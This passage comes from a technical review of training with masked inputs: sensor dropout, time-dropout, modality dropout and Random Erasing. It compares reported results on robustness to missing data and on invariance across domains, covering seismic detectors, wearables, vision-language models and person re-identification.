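The main detector, CEPHALON, is deliberately redundant. Its shared first stage feeds eight parallel "arms", whose averaged output goes to three separate classifiers. Training also switches off random arms and classifiers. Kurosawa compared it with three standard designs: a convolutional network, a temporal convolutional network (built for sequences) and a small transformer. All three trained with the same sensor dropout, optimiser and balanced sampling of examples, so these parts of the training could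 not account for differences between designs. Kurosawa also trained CEPHALON without sensor dropout. The table gives the AUC after removing random channels.

| Detector | Sensor dropout | None lost | Four lost | Seven lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | no | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON | yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Convolutional | yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
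| Transformer | yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

Sensor dropout raised CEPHALON's AUC by 0.24 when four channels were lost, without visibly reducing its performance on complete data. But the task is very easy with all eight channels, so a drop like the one in the room-change task could have gone unnoticed. CEPHALON's redundancy gave it no advantage over the convolutional networks, which did slightly better when four channels were lost and much better when seven were lost.

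Noise reversed that ranking. Kurosawa measured the noise level in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the noise is as powerful as the signal, and at −5 dB it is about three times as powerful. Each score in the next table is an average over three draws of noise.

| Detector | Sensor dropout | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | yes | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON, one arm and one classifier at test time | yes | about 0.96 | 0.853 |
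| CEPHALON | no | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Transformer | yes | about 0.89 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional | yes | about 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | about 0.82 | 0.502 |

At −5 dB, training CEPHALON without sensor dropout lowers performance by 0.30, while switching off its spare arms and classifiers lowers it by only 0.05. Kurosawa concludes that training with sensor dropout is the main cause of robustness to noise and that redundancy is secondary.

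The table doesn't support favoring training over architecture in general. Replacing CEPHALON with another design while keeping sensor dropout worsens the result by 0.20 to 0.40 at −5 dB. Kurosawa acknowledges that sensor dropout seems to interact with CEPHALON's more elaborate first stage. The redundancy test switches arms off only after training, so it can't show how much the network gained from training with random arms disabled, which the other designs never did. And because all three standard designs trained with sensor dropout, the study can't show whether it helped them against noise or lost channels.

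### Why hiding channels might help with noise

Kurosawa's explanation is that a detector that cannot rely on any one channel learns to combine many, and so is harder to mislead with noise. For a linear detector this is easy to check. Suppose all eight channels carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the detector adds them up with weights $w_c$ that sum to 1. The signal comes through at full strength, and the noise that remains has variance

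$$\sigma^2\sum_{c=1}^{8}w_c^2 .$$

Putting all the weight on one channel leaves a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, while spreading it equally leaves $\sigma^2/8$, an improvement of 9 dB. In a linear model whose features all have the same scale, masking penalises the sum of squared weights, which also determines this variance, so training the model for lost channels also prepares it for independent noise. Spreading the weight doesn't help if a passing lorry shakes all eight sensors together. The explanation is also incomplete for networks, since the convolutional networks had the same training and fell to chance.

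Kurosawa's method of adding noise may have favoured CEPHALON. The noise was scaled to the power of each recording, so loud events apparently received more noise than quiet stretches, whereas real noise does not grow to match each event. With this scaling, loudness could still reveal an event even when the noise hid its shape. In the borehole data, loudness was the main difference between events and background, and CEPHALON's AUC there was slightly higher at −10 dB (0.907) than at −5 dB (0.893). Kurosawa says the most important next step is to test with recorded borehole noise.

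The study also tested invariance, and the detector failed. After training on the earthquake and machine data alone, it had an AUC of 0.241 on the borehole data. This is well below the chance level of 0.5, although Kurosawa describes it as chance. The detector ranked a quiet recording above an event about three times in four, so some of the patterns it had learned were reversed in the new environment. The test was severe, because these environments differ far more than two hospitals do. Still, sensor dropout had made the detector tolerant of missing channels without making the signals it relied on transfer to new environments. Adding five labelled borehole examples of each class to the training data raised the AUC to 0.93, compared with 0.89 for training on those ten examples alone.

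### Hiding moments instead of channels

Sensors can also lose individual readings while continuing to work. *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (Erturk and Shanechi, 2025) introduces MRINE, a model that estimates a monkey's hand movements from two kinds of brain recording: the firing of individual nerve cells ("spikes"), read every 10 milliseconds, and the combined electrical activity of many cells, read every 50 milliseconds. MRINE learns how brain activity normally develops over time and uses this to predict the activity during gaps in the recordings.

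MRINE's "time-dropout" marks random moments as missing on each training step, separately for the two recordings and with a probability of 0.3 in these experiments. The model leaves those moments out of both its estimates and its loss. To measure the effect, Erturk and Shanechi trained MRINE with and without time-dropout, then deleted spike readings and 20% of the other recording at test time.

| Spike readings missing | Loss of accuracy without time-dropout | Loss of accuracy with time-dropout |
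|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 31.4% | 20.4% |

The benefit grew from 2.2 percentage points to 11. Short random gaps are easy to bridge because the readings on either side carry much of the same information. With 40% of the spike readings missing at random, the chance that five in a row are missing is 1%, but with 80% missing it is 33%. The model then depends much more on what it has learned about bridging gaps. These figures are relative to each model's own accuracy on fuller data, so they do not show whether time-dropout lowers accuracy when little is missing.

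### Wearables: artificial gaps on top of real ones

DropIn assumes complete training data, which smartwatches rarely supply. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained on day-long records from smartwatches and fitness trackers, with 26 measurements per minute derived from five sensors. None of the 1.6 million records was complete, and on average 49% of each was missing.

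LSM-2 combines the real gaps, which Xu and colleagues call "inherited", with artificial ones. In the notation used so far, where 1 means visible,

$$m = m_{\text{inherited}}\odot m_{\text{artificial}},$$

so a measurement is visible only if the device recorded it and the program did not hide it. This is masked pretraining, after which a simple linear classifier uses the network's internal features. Xu and colleagues score the reconstruction only on artificial gaps, since nobody knows the true values in the real ones. For each record the program randomly chooses to hide 80% of small patches, half of all time slices, or half of all channels, to imitate noise, a watch taken off and a sensor switched off.

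Both parts of the method helped. The table shows the error in reconstructing an hour-long gap, and the F1 scores for recognising anxiety and 20 kinds of exercise.

| Training | Reconstruction error | Anxiety, F1 | Exercise, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.45 | 0.683 | 0.474 |
| Without inherited gaps in the mask | 0.62 | 0.671 | 0.445 |
| Random patches only | 0.58 | 0.637 | 0.460 |

The gains in classification are modest. An ordinary supervised network scored 0.729 on the exercise task, far above any version of LSM-2 with its simple classifier. The inherited gaps can also be informative. For example, some sensors switch off in sleep mode, so a gap may indicate that the wearer is asleep.

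Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion*, combine real and artificial gaps in the same way, but train directly on activity labels. They simulate five kinds of failure, from isolated readings to an entire sensor unit, and add noise separately. They note that losing 30% of readings at random is not the same loss of information as losing a whole unit that supplies 30% of them. Training with these simulated failures also improved every competing model they tested on one of their three datasets. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for wearable-data models, also adds artificial gaps to real ones, including the loss of every channel from a watch or phone.

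Since LSM-2 both hides channels and reconstructs them, it doesn't show which of the two protects against sensor loss. Mohammadpour and Shaeri (2026), in *HeteroWear*, separated them. Their sensor dropout removes each type of sensor with probability 0.25, each body location with probability 0.25, and each remaining channel with probability 0.2, so any given channel is hidden 55% of the time. Their reconstruction task hides short stretches within sensors that are present. A further "consistency" objective trains the network to represent the same moment similarly when different sensors are visible. They pretrained the network on other datasets, then tested it on activity data from nine people:

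| Pretraining | F1, all channels | F1, half the channels removed | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.563 | 76.0% |
| Reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.560 | 73.9% |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.787 | 0.606 | 77.0% |
| Reconstruction and sensor dropout | 0.801 | 0.650 | 81.1% |
| All three | 0.823 | 0.691 | 84.0% |

Reconstruction alone did not protect against lost channels, but adding sensor dropout raised the score by 0.09 when half the channels were removed. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

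Mohammadpour and Shaeri also tested on devices that were absent from the labelled training data. Full pretraining raised average F1 from 0.602 to 0.668, which is encouraging for invariance. But the comparison network was trained without the pretraining data or sensor dropout, so the gain can't be attributed to masking.

### What the other sensors don't know

When a sensor fails, a model loses accuracy for two reasons. Some information has gone, and the model may also make poor use of what is left, for instance by treating a dead channel's zeros as real readings. Masking can fix only the poor use. Under squared error, even an ideal model that loses sensor $j$ suffers an increase of

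$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_{-j}]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for the readings of all the other sensors. The expression is the average squared change in the best prediction when sensor $j$ disappears. It is zero if the other sensors already lead to the same prediction, and no training method can reduce it otherwise.

In the earlier example with a strong feature A and a weak feature B, losing A increased the unmasked linear model's error. About 60% of that increase was unavoidable, because an ideal model's error would have risen by that much too. Better training could have prevented at most the other 40%.

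In Kurosawa's results, when four channels were lost, sensor dropout restored nearly all of CEPHALON's performance, so the surviving channels must have held almost all the information it needed. With seven lost, the temporal convolutional network scored 0.750, so one channel carries enough information for at least that score. CEPHALON scored 0.586, so it was failing to use some of that information.

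LSM-2 performs much worse when the missing sensor has no good substitute. Removing the accelerometer, which measures motion, cut its F1 for recognising exercise from 0.47 to 0.20. The F1 of an earlier version, which filled real gaps by interpolation, fell from 0.47 to 0.14. Removing the optical pulse sensor cut LSM-2's score for recognising high blood pressure only from 0.65 to 0.61, presumably because the other sensors carry related information. Testing a model trained without accelerometer data would show how much of the fall to 0.20 was unavoidable.

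The best mask rate also depends on redundancy, and Bacciu and Crecchi recommend choosing it partly by how much the inputs overlap. The kitchen's five presence sensors overlapped heavily, and the network trained with 70% of its inputs masked had the lowest test error. The four office receivers each provided different information, and a network trained at the same rate did little better than guessing. If a watch must still recognise exercise after its accelerometer fails, it needs a second source of motion data, whatever the mask rate.

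## Missing data types: dropping whole images, texts or recordings in training

A network trained only on complete pairs of pictures and captions often does worse on captions alone than one trained without pictures. Modality dropout, which hides a whole modality during training, recovers most of the lost performance and typically lowers performance on complete inputs by less than two percentage points. It works best when the modalities carry the same information. Nearly all the evidence concerns missing inputs rather than invariance, and on one dataset, training for missing pictures rewards the network for learning a shortcut.

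### Why complete pairs are poor practice for incomplete ones

Suppose a network has to detect sarcasm in captioned photographs. "Lovely weather" is sincere under a picture of sunshine and sarcastic under a picture of a flood. If cheerful captions and pictures are coded as +1 and gloomy ones as −1, the product of caption and picture is +1 when they agree and −1 when they clash, so a network that computes the product is always right. If a missing picture is replaced with a zero, the product is zero for every caption, and the network can't tell sarcastic captions from sincere ones. Yet the captions may be informative by themselves. If 70% of the cheerful ones and 30% of the gloomy ones were sarcastic, a network trained on captions alone would be right 70% of the time.

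In the per-pattern formula for masked training, the loss has a separate term for each pattern of missing inputs. Training only on complete image-caption pairs gives the caption-only pattern zero weight, so the network isn't trained to give a sensible answer when the image is missing.

In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on nine network designs and three datasets. The task in Hateful Memes is to judge whether a meme is hateful, and in SNLI-VE it is to judge whether a sentence is true of a photograph. IU-XRay pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The table gives F1 scores for cross-attention, a design in which the network's representations of text and image draw heavily on each other.

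| Dataset | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.664 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.688 | 0.684 | 0.576 |
| IU-XRay | 0.846 | 0.810 | 0.800 |

With the image removed, the network trained on both images and text scored below the text-only network in all 27 combinations of design and dataset, though by less than 0.01 in 11 of them. Removing the image lowered its score by 0.047 on average. The text-only network averaged only 0.014 below the score on complete pairs, so about 70% of the loss came from poor use of the text. The missing image accounts for at most the remaining 0.014, since a better text-only network might have narrowed that difference.

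The same thing happened in reverse when Sui and colleagues removed the text from cross-attention networks. It also happened on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. A network trained on both pictures and text scored 50.8% when tested with both and 38.9% when tested without pictures, while a text-only network scored 47.2%. The network trained on both scored 39.9% when given the wrong pictures, so missing pictures did about as much harm as wrong ones.

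### Tracing the dependence to one layer

Sui and colleagues looked for the cause in the layers that combine text and image. Each layer responds strongly to inputs that point in certain directions and weakly to others. They measured the angles between the strongest directions in the network trained on both text and images and those in the text-only network. After they adjusted for differences between families of designs, the average angle had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss from removing the image.

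That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the network used the text perfectly, a more useful image would change the layer more during training, and losing that image would reduce performance more.

Their editing experiment is more convincing. They rotated the strongest directions in one layer three quarters of the way toward those of the text-only network and left the rest of the network unchanged. For cross-attention on SNLI-VE, this raised the score without images from 0.664 to 0.744, closing about half the gap to the text-only network's score, and barely changed the score on complete pairs. The directions therefore cause part of the failure in that network. The same edit did not help in BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model, perhaps because the dependence is spread over many layers.

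### Training with and without the image

The more direct remedy is to include text-only examples in training. Sui and colleagues did this on SNLI-VE by computing two losses for every example, one with the image and one without:

$$L = L_{\text{both}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the average loss under modality dropout that hides the image with probability 1/3. The table compares training on this loss with ordinary training on complete pairs.

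| Design | Text-only network | No image, ordinary training | No image, joint training | Both, ordinary training | Both, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 0.819 | 0.664 | 0.799 | 0.866 | 0.857 |
| CLIP, mean pooling | 0.765 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.812 |

Joint training closed 88% of the gap to the text-only network for cross-attention, 91% for the CLIP design (which averages separate representations of text and image) and 64% for BLIP-2. It reduced performance on complete pairs by between 0.005 and 0.014. That is a good trade-off for cross-attention and BLIP-2 but a poor one for the CLIP design, where the image had improved performance by only 0.001 to begin with. After joint training, the CLIP network did better without the image than with it.

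SNLI-VE also shows that the two claims for masking can differ greatly. Nobody can tell whether "a man is asleep" is true of a photograph they haven't seen, yet the basic text-only networks scored about 0.82. That is well above guessing, since an image-only network scored 0.687 in every run, presumably by always giving the same answer. The wording of the sentences must reveal the answers, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that critics have raised this problem. Relying on such clues is a shortcut, because sentences from another source may not contain them.

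Training without the image rewards the network for learning those clues, so some of its new robustness on SNLI-VE comes from guessing better from the wording. It is unclear from the experiment whether the network also relies more on the wording when the picture is present. The underlying failure isn't limited to this dataset, though, because the text-only networks also performed better on data without such clues.

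### Two copies of the same heartbeat

Modality dropout has succeeded most clearly where one modality repeats the information in the other. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a language model that interprets electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The model receives each recording both as a series of numbers and as an image plotted from those numbers. Modality dropout hid one of the two, chosen at random, in half of the training examples. When both were present, the program swapped their order 10% of the time.

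| Training | Accuracy, numbers and picture | Accuracy, picture missing |
|---|---|---|
| Without modality dropout | 81.99% | 36.77% |
| With modality dropout | 80.29% | 77.91% |

Dropout recovered 41 percentage points with the picture missing and lowered performance on complete input by 1.7 points. The picture adds no information, so better training could in principle have prevented the entire original 45-point fall. Few pairs of modalities overlap this completely, so the recovery should be smaller in other applications.

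The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because a language model graded the diagnoses and the accuracy figure counts a diagnosis as correct even if it earned only partial credit for its supporting evidence. This could change the small drop in accuracy on complete input, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 41 points.

Jin and colleagues also offer a guarantee, which follows from simple arithmetic. Under their settings, the average training loss is

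$$0.25\,L_{\text{numbers}}+0.25\,L_{\text{picture}}+0.45\,L_{\text{both}}+0.05\,L_{\text{swapped}}.$$

None of these losses can be negative, so $L_{\text{numbers}}$ can be at most four times the average and $L_{\text{swapped}}$ at most twenty times. These bounds are too loose to predict an accuracy of 77.91%.

### Motion, muscles and gaze

The modalities overlap much less in *PULSE*, by Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026). They recorded volunteers doing everyday tasks such as clearing a table or packing a suitcase, and trained a network to recognise which of eight tasks a recording showed. The network used motion capture, inertial sensors on the hands, muscle activity in the right forearm, and eye tracking. Over five splits of the volunteers, they compared training without dropout with training in which each modality was dropped at a rate of 0.3.

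With all four modalities available, the F1 score was 0.460 without dropout and 0.480 with it. Every test volunteer was new to the network, so this comparison is also a mild test of invariance. But the standard deviation between splits was 0.063, so the improvement may well be chance. Dropout showed no sign of hurting performance here, unlike in the previous two experiments.

The network trained with dropout still performed poorly when it had only one modality. The table compares its scores with those of networks trained on that modality alone.

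| Available modality | Network trained with dropout | Network trained on this modality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 0.394 | 0.449 |
| Inertial sensors | 0.318 | 0.332 |
| Muscle activity | 0.153 | 0.202 |

The comparison favors the specialists, since each score is the best of three designs and comes from one training run per split. Even so, the network trained with dropout rarely saw these cases in training. If the program drops the four modalities independently, any given one is the only one left in just $0.7\times0.3^3$ of draws, or about 2%.

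Without motion capture, the score fell from 0.480 to 0.338, even with the other three modalities present. This was barely above the 0.318 from inertial sensors alone, so muscle activity and gaze could not make up for the loss.

### More missing at test than in training

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of combining modalities on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets. They hid either whole channels, such as one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram, or stretches of time within channels, at rates of 20% and 50%. Losing whole channels lowered the AUC more than losing stretches of time on seven of the nine datasets.

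The design of the network mattered too. Four of the six models use a "mixture of experts", which passes each input through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Zheng and colleagues grouped one of the four, MIRA, with models that treat each channel independently. The other three, as a group, lost the most AUC from missing channels in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and rate. ShaSpec, which lost the least over all conditions, separates what the modalities share from what is specific to each. Its AUC fell by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.049 for the worst mixture-of-experts model.

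In these runs, the training data had the same rate of gaps as the test data, and each training example kept the same gaps throughout, so they don't test modality dropout itself. One model, Maestro, added its own dropout, which rose to 40% during training. On a dataset of wearers' activities, its AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.864 when half the channels were missing, a larger drop than for any of the other five models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this kind of dropout helps within the range used in training.

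That reading is doubtful. The training data in this test already lacked half their channels, so dropping 40% of the rest would have hidden about 70% in total, more than the test did. Maestro was also not trained without its dropout, so the results don't show whether dropout helped at either rate.

A transfer experiment addresses the question more directly. Three models were trained on one collection of electrocardiograms, and the researchers then refitted only the final step of each on complete recordings from another collection, Chapman-Shaoxing. Channels were missing only during testing. The table compares the resulting drops in AUC with those of models trained on Chapman-Shaoxing data that already had gaps. Half the channels were missing in both cases.

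| Model | Gaps in training and test | Gaps only in test, after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| ShaSpec | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.046 | 0.070 |

The falls were 1.5 to 2.4 times as large when the models had not trained with gaps. We would expect this if training with gaps helps, but the change of dataset could also explain the difference.

### Elaborate methods and a simple baseline

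Researchers have proposed many specialized architectures for combining modalities, some designed to reconstruct missing ones or work without them. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 published methods and compared them with a simple baseline on nine datasets, with up to 23 modalities and 488,131 samples.

The baseline turns each modality into one or more lists of numbers of a standard length and passes them to a transformer. If a modality is missing, the baseline excludes it from the attention step, as *SHIFT* does with missing genes. For example, if an image, a text and a heart trace would get attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then without the image the text and heart trace get 0.6 and 0.4. The baseline doesn't use a fill value for the image or try to reconstruct it.

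No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating this baseline by over one percentage point across the datasets. The strongest competitors had about a 70% probability of a practical tie with it, and three methods were almost certainly worse. Rheude and colleagues blame weak evaluation for many earlier claims of progress. None of the papers they surveyed reported tuning the models' settings or testing for statistical significance.

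This comparison measures overall accuracy and doesn't isolate how well each method handles missing data. Sui and colleagues' results are more specific and support the same conclusion. They tried three specialised missing-modality methods with cross-attention on their three datasets. These methods did better than leaving the image out in only two of the nine cases, both on SNLI-VE, where the best scored 0.722. Joint training with and without the image reached 0.799. However, the specialised methods were mostly meant for problems with more than two modalities, where more information remains when one is missing.

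Excluding a missing modality from attention avoids a misleading fill value, but it doesn't replace training with that modality dropped. A network trained only on complete sets has never had to predict from the remaining modalities alone.

### Matching the mask to the gap

Randomly masking individual features can hide much of the data without imitating the loss of a whole modality. If a network turns an image into 1,000 numbers and the program hides each independently with probability 0.5, the chance of hiding them all is about $10^{-301}$. The network nearly always has around 500 numbers left, and because their content overlaps, it can still rely on the image. This is why *MIST* hides whole tissue slides as well as individual genes, and why some sensor dropout schemes for wearables hide every sensor at one body location together.

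The street-tree experiment by Nguyen and colleagues only partly supports this argument, because hiding whole photographs in training helped with street photographs but not with aerial ones.

Zheng and colleagues provide a sharper example, although their study concerns filling gaps rather than masking a classifier's inputs. They trained a generative model to reconstruct hidden stretches of each electrocardiogram lead from the rest of that lead. When the test gaps were of the same kind, filling them in raised the average AUC of all three classifiers, by up to 0.038. When whole leads were missing, it lowered the AUC by 0.006 to 0.028, because the model had no surviving part of the lead to work from and could not use the other eleven. Training it on missing leads would not have been enough to fix this without access to the other leads.

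The dropout rate for each data type matters as well as the unit dropped. In Liang and colleagues' collection, about 19% of recordings lack motion capture and only about 1% lack muscle data, but their training drops both at a rate of 0.3. For a network meant for those recordings, training would be more useful if it dropped motion capture more often than muscle data. Equal rates make more sense for a network that will be used in a laboratory with different equipment, where nobody yet knows which sensor will be absent.

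## Person re-identification: erasing patches helps on known cameras and hurts on new ones

Erasing random rectangles from training photographs makes a network better at recognising people on the cameras that took those photographs, but worse on new cameras. The test photographs are complete, so this is a test of invariance, and random masking fails it. Researchers have reported the same pattern since 2019 with several kinds of network. The most likely explanation is that erasing leads a network to learn more about its training cameras, though the evidence for that is indirect.

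### Finding the same person on another camera

Person re-identification means finding photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. Given one photograph, the query, the system ranks a gallery of stored photographs by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

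Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked photograph shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on how high the other correct photographs rank. For each correct photograph, we calculate the share of photographs ranked at or above it that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's score, and mAP is the average score over all queries. If a query has two correct photographs and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the query scores 0.75. If they rank second and third, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, so the query scores 0.58 and also counts as a rank-1 failure.

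Most of the experiments below use two datasets. Market-1501 has photographs of 1,501 people from six cameras, with 751 people for training and 750 for testing. DukeMTMC-reID ("Duke" below) comes from eight cameras in a different place, with 702 people for training and another 702 as queries. The test people never appear in the training data, so to do well even on known cameras, a network must apply what it has learned to new people. When a network trained on Market-1501 is tested on Duke, the cameras, streets and lighting are new too.

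### Cutout and Random Erasing

Two groups proposed erasing parts of training images in August 2017. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, blanked out one contiguous region of each image. They described this as dropout applied to the input, with neighbouring pixels dropped together because they are related. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, they used squares of 16 by 16, a quarter of the picture.

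*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) varied the size and shape of the erased region. The program leaves half of the training images unchanged. For each of the others, it draws a rectangle with a random position, an area between 2% and 40% of the image, and a height-to-width ratio between 0.3 and 3.33. It redraws until the rectangle fits inside the image, then gives each pixel in the rectangle its own random value. For re-identification, Zhong and colleagues lowered the maximum area to 20%.

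They compared four fill values on CIFAR-10, using test images from the same source as the training images:

| Fill | Test error |
|---|---|
| No erasing | 5.17% |
| A random value for each pixel | 4.31% |
| The average colour of a large photograph collection | 4.35% |
| Black | 4.62% |
| White | 4.85% |

Every fill worked better than no erasing, and random values and the average colour worked almost equally well. Hiding scattered pixels instead of a rectangle raised the error to 5.37% with 0.1% of pixels hidden and to 6.23% with 5% hidden.

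Zhong and colleagues hoped that a network trained this way would recognise an object from its overall structure, even when something blocked part of it. In re-identification, that would mean using more of the body. If a network identifies a woman by her red backpack, covering the backpack with a rectangle during training encourages it to learn her shoes and hair too.

Their occlusion test supports the first claim, that masking makes a network robust to missing inputs. When they covered half of each CIFAR-10 test image, the error was 75% for an ordinary network and 56% for one trained with erasing. The test rectangles had the same random fill as the training rectangles, though, so the network might handle a parked car or a lamp post less well.

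Random Erasing also improved re-identification on known cameras. Zhong and colleagues tested seven networks on Market-1501, Duke and two versions of CUHK03, and erasing raised both measures every time. With one network based on ResNet-50, rank-1 accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.2% on Market-1501 and from 30.3% to 41.5% on the version of CUHK03 with hand-drawn boxes around the people.

CUHK03 has relatively little training data, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the large gain there to less overfitting. On the version with automatically detected boxes, ResNet-50 did worse than the smaller ResNet-34 without erasing but better with it, as we would expect if the larger network had been overfitting.

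### Why erasing could help a network learn rarer features

Oh and Yun (2024) give the strongest theoretical case for erasing in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*. They prove that, in a simplified model of images, Cutout lets a network learn useful features that training on complete images misses, even when that training continues long after the network gets every training image right.

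In their model, an image is a row of patches and belongs to one of two classes, such as cat or dog. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class. Some features are common, such as a cat's face, while others are rare or very rare, such as a tail seen from an odd angle. A second patch holds strong noise, and the rest hold weaker background noise. The noise is unrelated to the class, but it differs from image to image, so a network can memorise it and use it to recognise individual training images.

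The network learns features and noise at different speeds. Early in training, its response to a feature grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images that contain it, while its response to a noise patch grows in proportion to the squared strength of the noise. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a common feature appears in 4,000 images, a rare one in 500 and a very rare one in 50, and that the strong and weak noise have squared strengths of 1,500 and 150. The order of learning is then:

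1. Common features (4,000)
2. Strong noise (1,500)
3. Rare features (500)
4. Background noise (150)
5. Very rare features (50)

An ordinary network learns the common features first. It then memorises the strong noise in the remaining images before it has learned much about their rare features. Once it classifies those images correctly with high confidence, their loss is close to zero and drives almost no further learning. The network gets every training image right, but it can only guess on a new image with a rare feature, because the memorised noise is absent.

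Cutout sometimes hides the strong noise while leaving the feature visible. With eight patches, of which Cutout hides two, this happens in

$$\frac{2}{8}\times\frac{6}{7}\approx 21\%$$

of draws. In those draws, the network has to use either the feature or the background noise, and it learns a rare feature faster than it memorises background noise. Very rare features are still too slow. There are six patches of background noise, so hiding two patches always leaves some of it to memorise.

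Training with CutMix also teaches the network the very rare features. CutMix cuts patches from one image, pastes them into another and mixes the labels in the same proportions. If three of an image's eight patches come from a cat picture and five from a dog picture, the label is three-eighths cat and five-eighths dog. Oh and Yun prove that the loss is lowest when every patch contributes equally to the network's output, whether it holds a common feature, a very rare one or noise. The network therefore has to learn all the features, but it also memorises the noise, which they acknowledge could harm performance on real images.

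In each case, the network guesses right on half of the images whose features it failed to learn, so test accuracy is 1 minus half the share of those images. If 80% of images have common features, 15% rare and 5% very rare, the limits are 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. Oh and Yun ran a small simulation with those frequencies, and the three methods learned the features the theory predicts.

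The proofs cover only a very simple network, but results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with them. A much larger network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 96.1% with Cutout and 96.3% with CutMix. Oh and Yun also checked whether the images each network still misclassified were unusual, using a published score for how typical an image is of its class. The average score of these images fell slightly, as predicted, from 0.687 with ordinary training to 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix.

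Oh and Yun's theory doesn't extend to new cameras, because its model of the data contains no shortcuts. Every feature is a true sign of the class in both the training and test images, and everything else is noise unrelated to the class, so learning one more feature can only help. Real photographs do contain shortcuts. If a man in the training data walked past only one camera, the paving behind him helps to identify him. That paving would count as a rare feature in the theory, and Cutout would help the network learn it.

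### Better at home, worse elsewhere

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*, tested erasing on both known and new cameras. To build a simple, strong recipe for re-identification, they added six training tricks, one at a time, to a standard ResNet-50 network. The first was to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and the second was Random Erasing, with rectangles covering up to 40% of the image. To check whether the tricks merely suited the training dataset, they also tested each version on the other dataset.

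The table gives rank-1 accuracy followed by mAP, in percent. "Basic" means the standard network with only the learning-rate trick, and "full" means all the tricks.

| Recipe | Market, tested on Market | Market, tested on Duke | Duke, tested on Duke | Duke, tested on Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no erasing | 88.7 / 75.2 | 26.3 / 14.1 | 80.6 / 65.1 | 39.7 / 17.4 |
| Basic, with erasing | 91.3 / 79.3 | 21.5 / 10.2 | 81.5 / 68.3 | 32.5 / 13.5 |
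| Full, with erasing | 94.5 / 85.9 | 27.5 / 15.0 | 86.4 / 76.4 | 47.4 / 21.4 |
| Full, no erasing | – | 41.4 / 25.7 | – | 54.3 / 25.5 |

Adding erasing to the basic recipe raised mAP on Market-1501 from 75.2% to 79.3%, but it cut the Market-trained network's rank-1 accuracy on Duke from 26.3% to 21.5%. The Duke-trained network also improved on its own cameras and got worse on the others. Changing cameras lowered accuracy far more than erasing did, since even the best Market-trained network ranked the right person first in only 41.4% of Duke queries. Still, erasing widened the gap between known and new cameras, which a method that produced invariance should have narrowed.

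Removing erasing from the full recipe had an even larger effect. Rank-1 accuracy rose from 27.5% to 41.4% on Duke and from 47.4% to 54.3% on Market-1501. Even with erasing included, the full recipe scored higher on new cameras than the standard network, because the other tricks more than made up for the loss. Comparing only those two would not have revealed the problem.

Erasing also reduced the benefit of those other tricks for the network trained on Market and tested on Duke. The four that came after erasing raised its accuracy by 15.1 points when erasing was left out, but by only 6.0 points when it was included. For the Duke-trained network, the gain was about 15 points either way, so this effect may depend on the dataset.

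Label smoothing, another of the tricks, also reduces overfitting, by discouraging the network from being too confident about the identities in the training data. Adding it raised rank-1 accuracy on both known and new cameras, in both directions, so the fall isn't a general effect of methods that reduce overfitting.

Luo and colleagues infer that masking parts of the training images lets the network learn more about the training domain, which makes it perform worse on other domains. None of the comparisons in the table tests this inference. Luo and colleagues repeat it, with the same figures, in an extended version of the paper, *A Strong Baseline and Batch Normalization Neck for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019).

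This pattern is the opposite of the *SHIFT* glioblastoma results, where masking lowered the score in the training collection and raised it in new hospitals. An ideal network would show neither effect. In real networks, masking can evidently improve or worsen performance on complete inputs from a new environment.

### Later checks

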